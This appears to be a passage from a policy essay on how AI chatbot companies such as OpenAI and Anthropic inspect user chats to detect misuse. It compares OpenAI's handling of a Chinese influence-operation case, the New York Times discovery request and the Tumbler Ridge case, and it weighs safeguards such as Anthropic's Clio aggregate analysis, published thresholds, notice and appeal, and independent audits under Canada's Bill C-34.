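A parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left in early December and will turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. Most of the argument has been about an age limit for social media and the definition of online hate, not chatbots and the police.

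### Is OpenAI being inconsistent?

When the Chinese case became public, some readers objected that OpenAI was reading users' chats while fighting in court to keep the New York Times from seeing them. OpenAI could reply that the two situations differed in purpose, scale and who received the chats.

OpenAI was looking for abuse of its own service, while the newspaper wanted evidence for a copyright claim. Almost everyone whose chats were in the newspaper's sample of 20 million had nothing to do with the dispute. But unlike the newspaper, which had to justify its purpose to a judge, OpenAI did not have to justify its own to anyone outside the company.

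OpenAI's investigation was smaller in scale than the newspaper's request only if we count what people read. Its investigators published the contents of one account, while the newspaper asked for 20 million chats. But to find such accounts, OpenAI's software may search far more chats than that, and the company does not publish how many its staff then read.

OpenAI already held the chats, while the newspaper's lawyers would be new recipients. But the lawyers get chats without identifying details and must keep them confidential, whereas OpenAI publicly described the Chinese user's chats, though it withheld the user's name.

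Tumbler Ridge is a better test because it also involves a single dangerous user. OpenAI told Canadian police about the attacker's second account when it found it, but refused to give the chat history to the British Columbia government, according to Weichel. The distinction is defensible, since the police were investigating a crime and the province went on to sue. It is also convenient for OpenAI, which published chats showing its model refusing to help a Chinese operation but withheld chats that might help prove negligence.

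The charge of hypocrisy is only partly fair, because a company can reasonably look for abuse and still resist a court opponent's broad demand. The lack of oversight is a more serious problem, since a judge decided what the New York Times could see and on what conditions, while OpenAI set its own conditions for the Chinese user's chats.

### Which safeguards would help?

The least intrusive approach is to study chats in groups, so that employees don't need to read individual ones. In December 2024, Anthropic described a system called Clio that does this. A Claude model records the topic and other features of each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Clio then groups similar conversations, and a model summarizes each group. Clio drops groups too small to protect the people in them, and analysts see the summaries of the rest.

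Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts that were producing spam, even though each conversation looked harmless on its own. It has since used the system mainly for research, including the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude at work. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing applies a similar idea to enforcement.

Clio would probably have missed the Chinese user, because it drops small groups to protect privacy and this was one person editing a monthly report. Aggregate analysis can show a company what kinds of misuse are common, but someone still has to read the chats before accusing a particular person.

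Published thresholds would let users know when that happens. Geist wants companies to disclose their standards for escalating a case and yearly totals of what they pass to the authorities. Bill C-34 would require part of this, but only for threats of death or serious injury, so it would not cover influence operations. It also would not specifically require companies to count the users they flag, the chats their staff read or the people they wrongly report. People running influence operations could exploit a very detailed threshold, but they would learn little from a yearly count of mistaken bans.

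Notice and appeal would help people like the human-rights researcher in the base-rate example, who could explain why the notes were in the account. But immediate notice would help a real operator destroy evidence. A company could delay notice until it had finished the investigation, as OpenAI already does when a court orders secrecy. The company could also notify people it investigated and cleared, who otherwise have no reason to complain.

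Deciding how much to quote is a harder trade-off. OpenAI paraphrased the Chinese user's reports, which protected people but left outsiders with less to check. A sensible rule might allow longer quotations about staff, methods and targets' public accounts but forbid anything that identifies a private person, though the user's superiors might still recognise the text.

An outside audit would avoid most of this trade-off, because an auditor bound by confidentiality could compare the unpublished chats with the published account. Bill C-34 would not provide for such an audit. It would let accredited researchers request some of the data listed in a chatbot company's inventories, but those inventories leave out the conversations.

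The auditor should also see a random sample of bans, including those OpenAI never wrote about. If 50 bans in a sample of 1,000 were mistakes, the true error rate would probably lie between about 3.6% and 6.4%. One more person would then read private chats, some of them from innocent users. That seems justified, since OpenAI's employees can already read those chats and nobody outside the company can tell how often they ban users by mistake.
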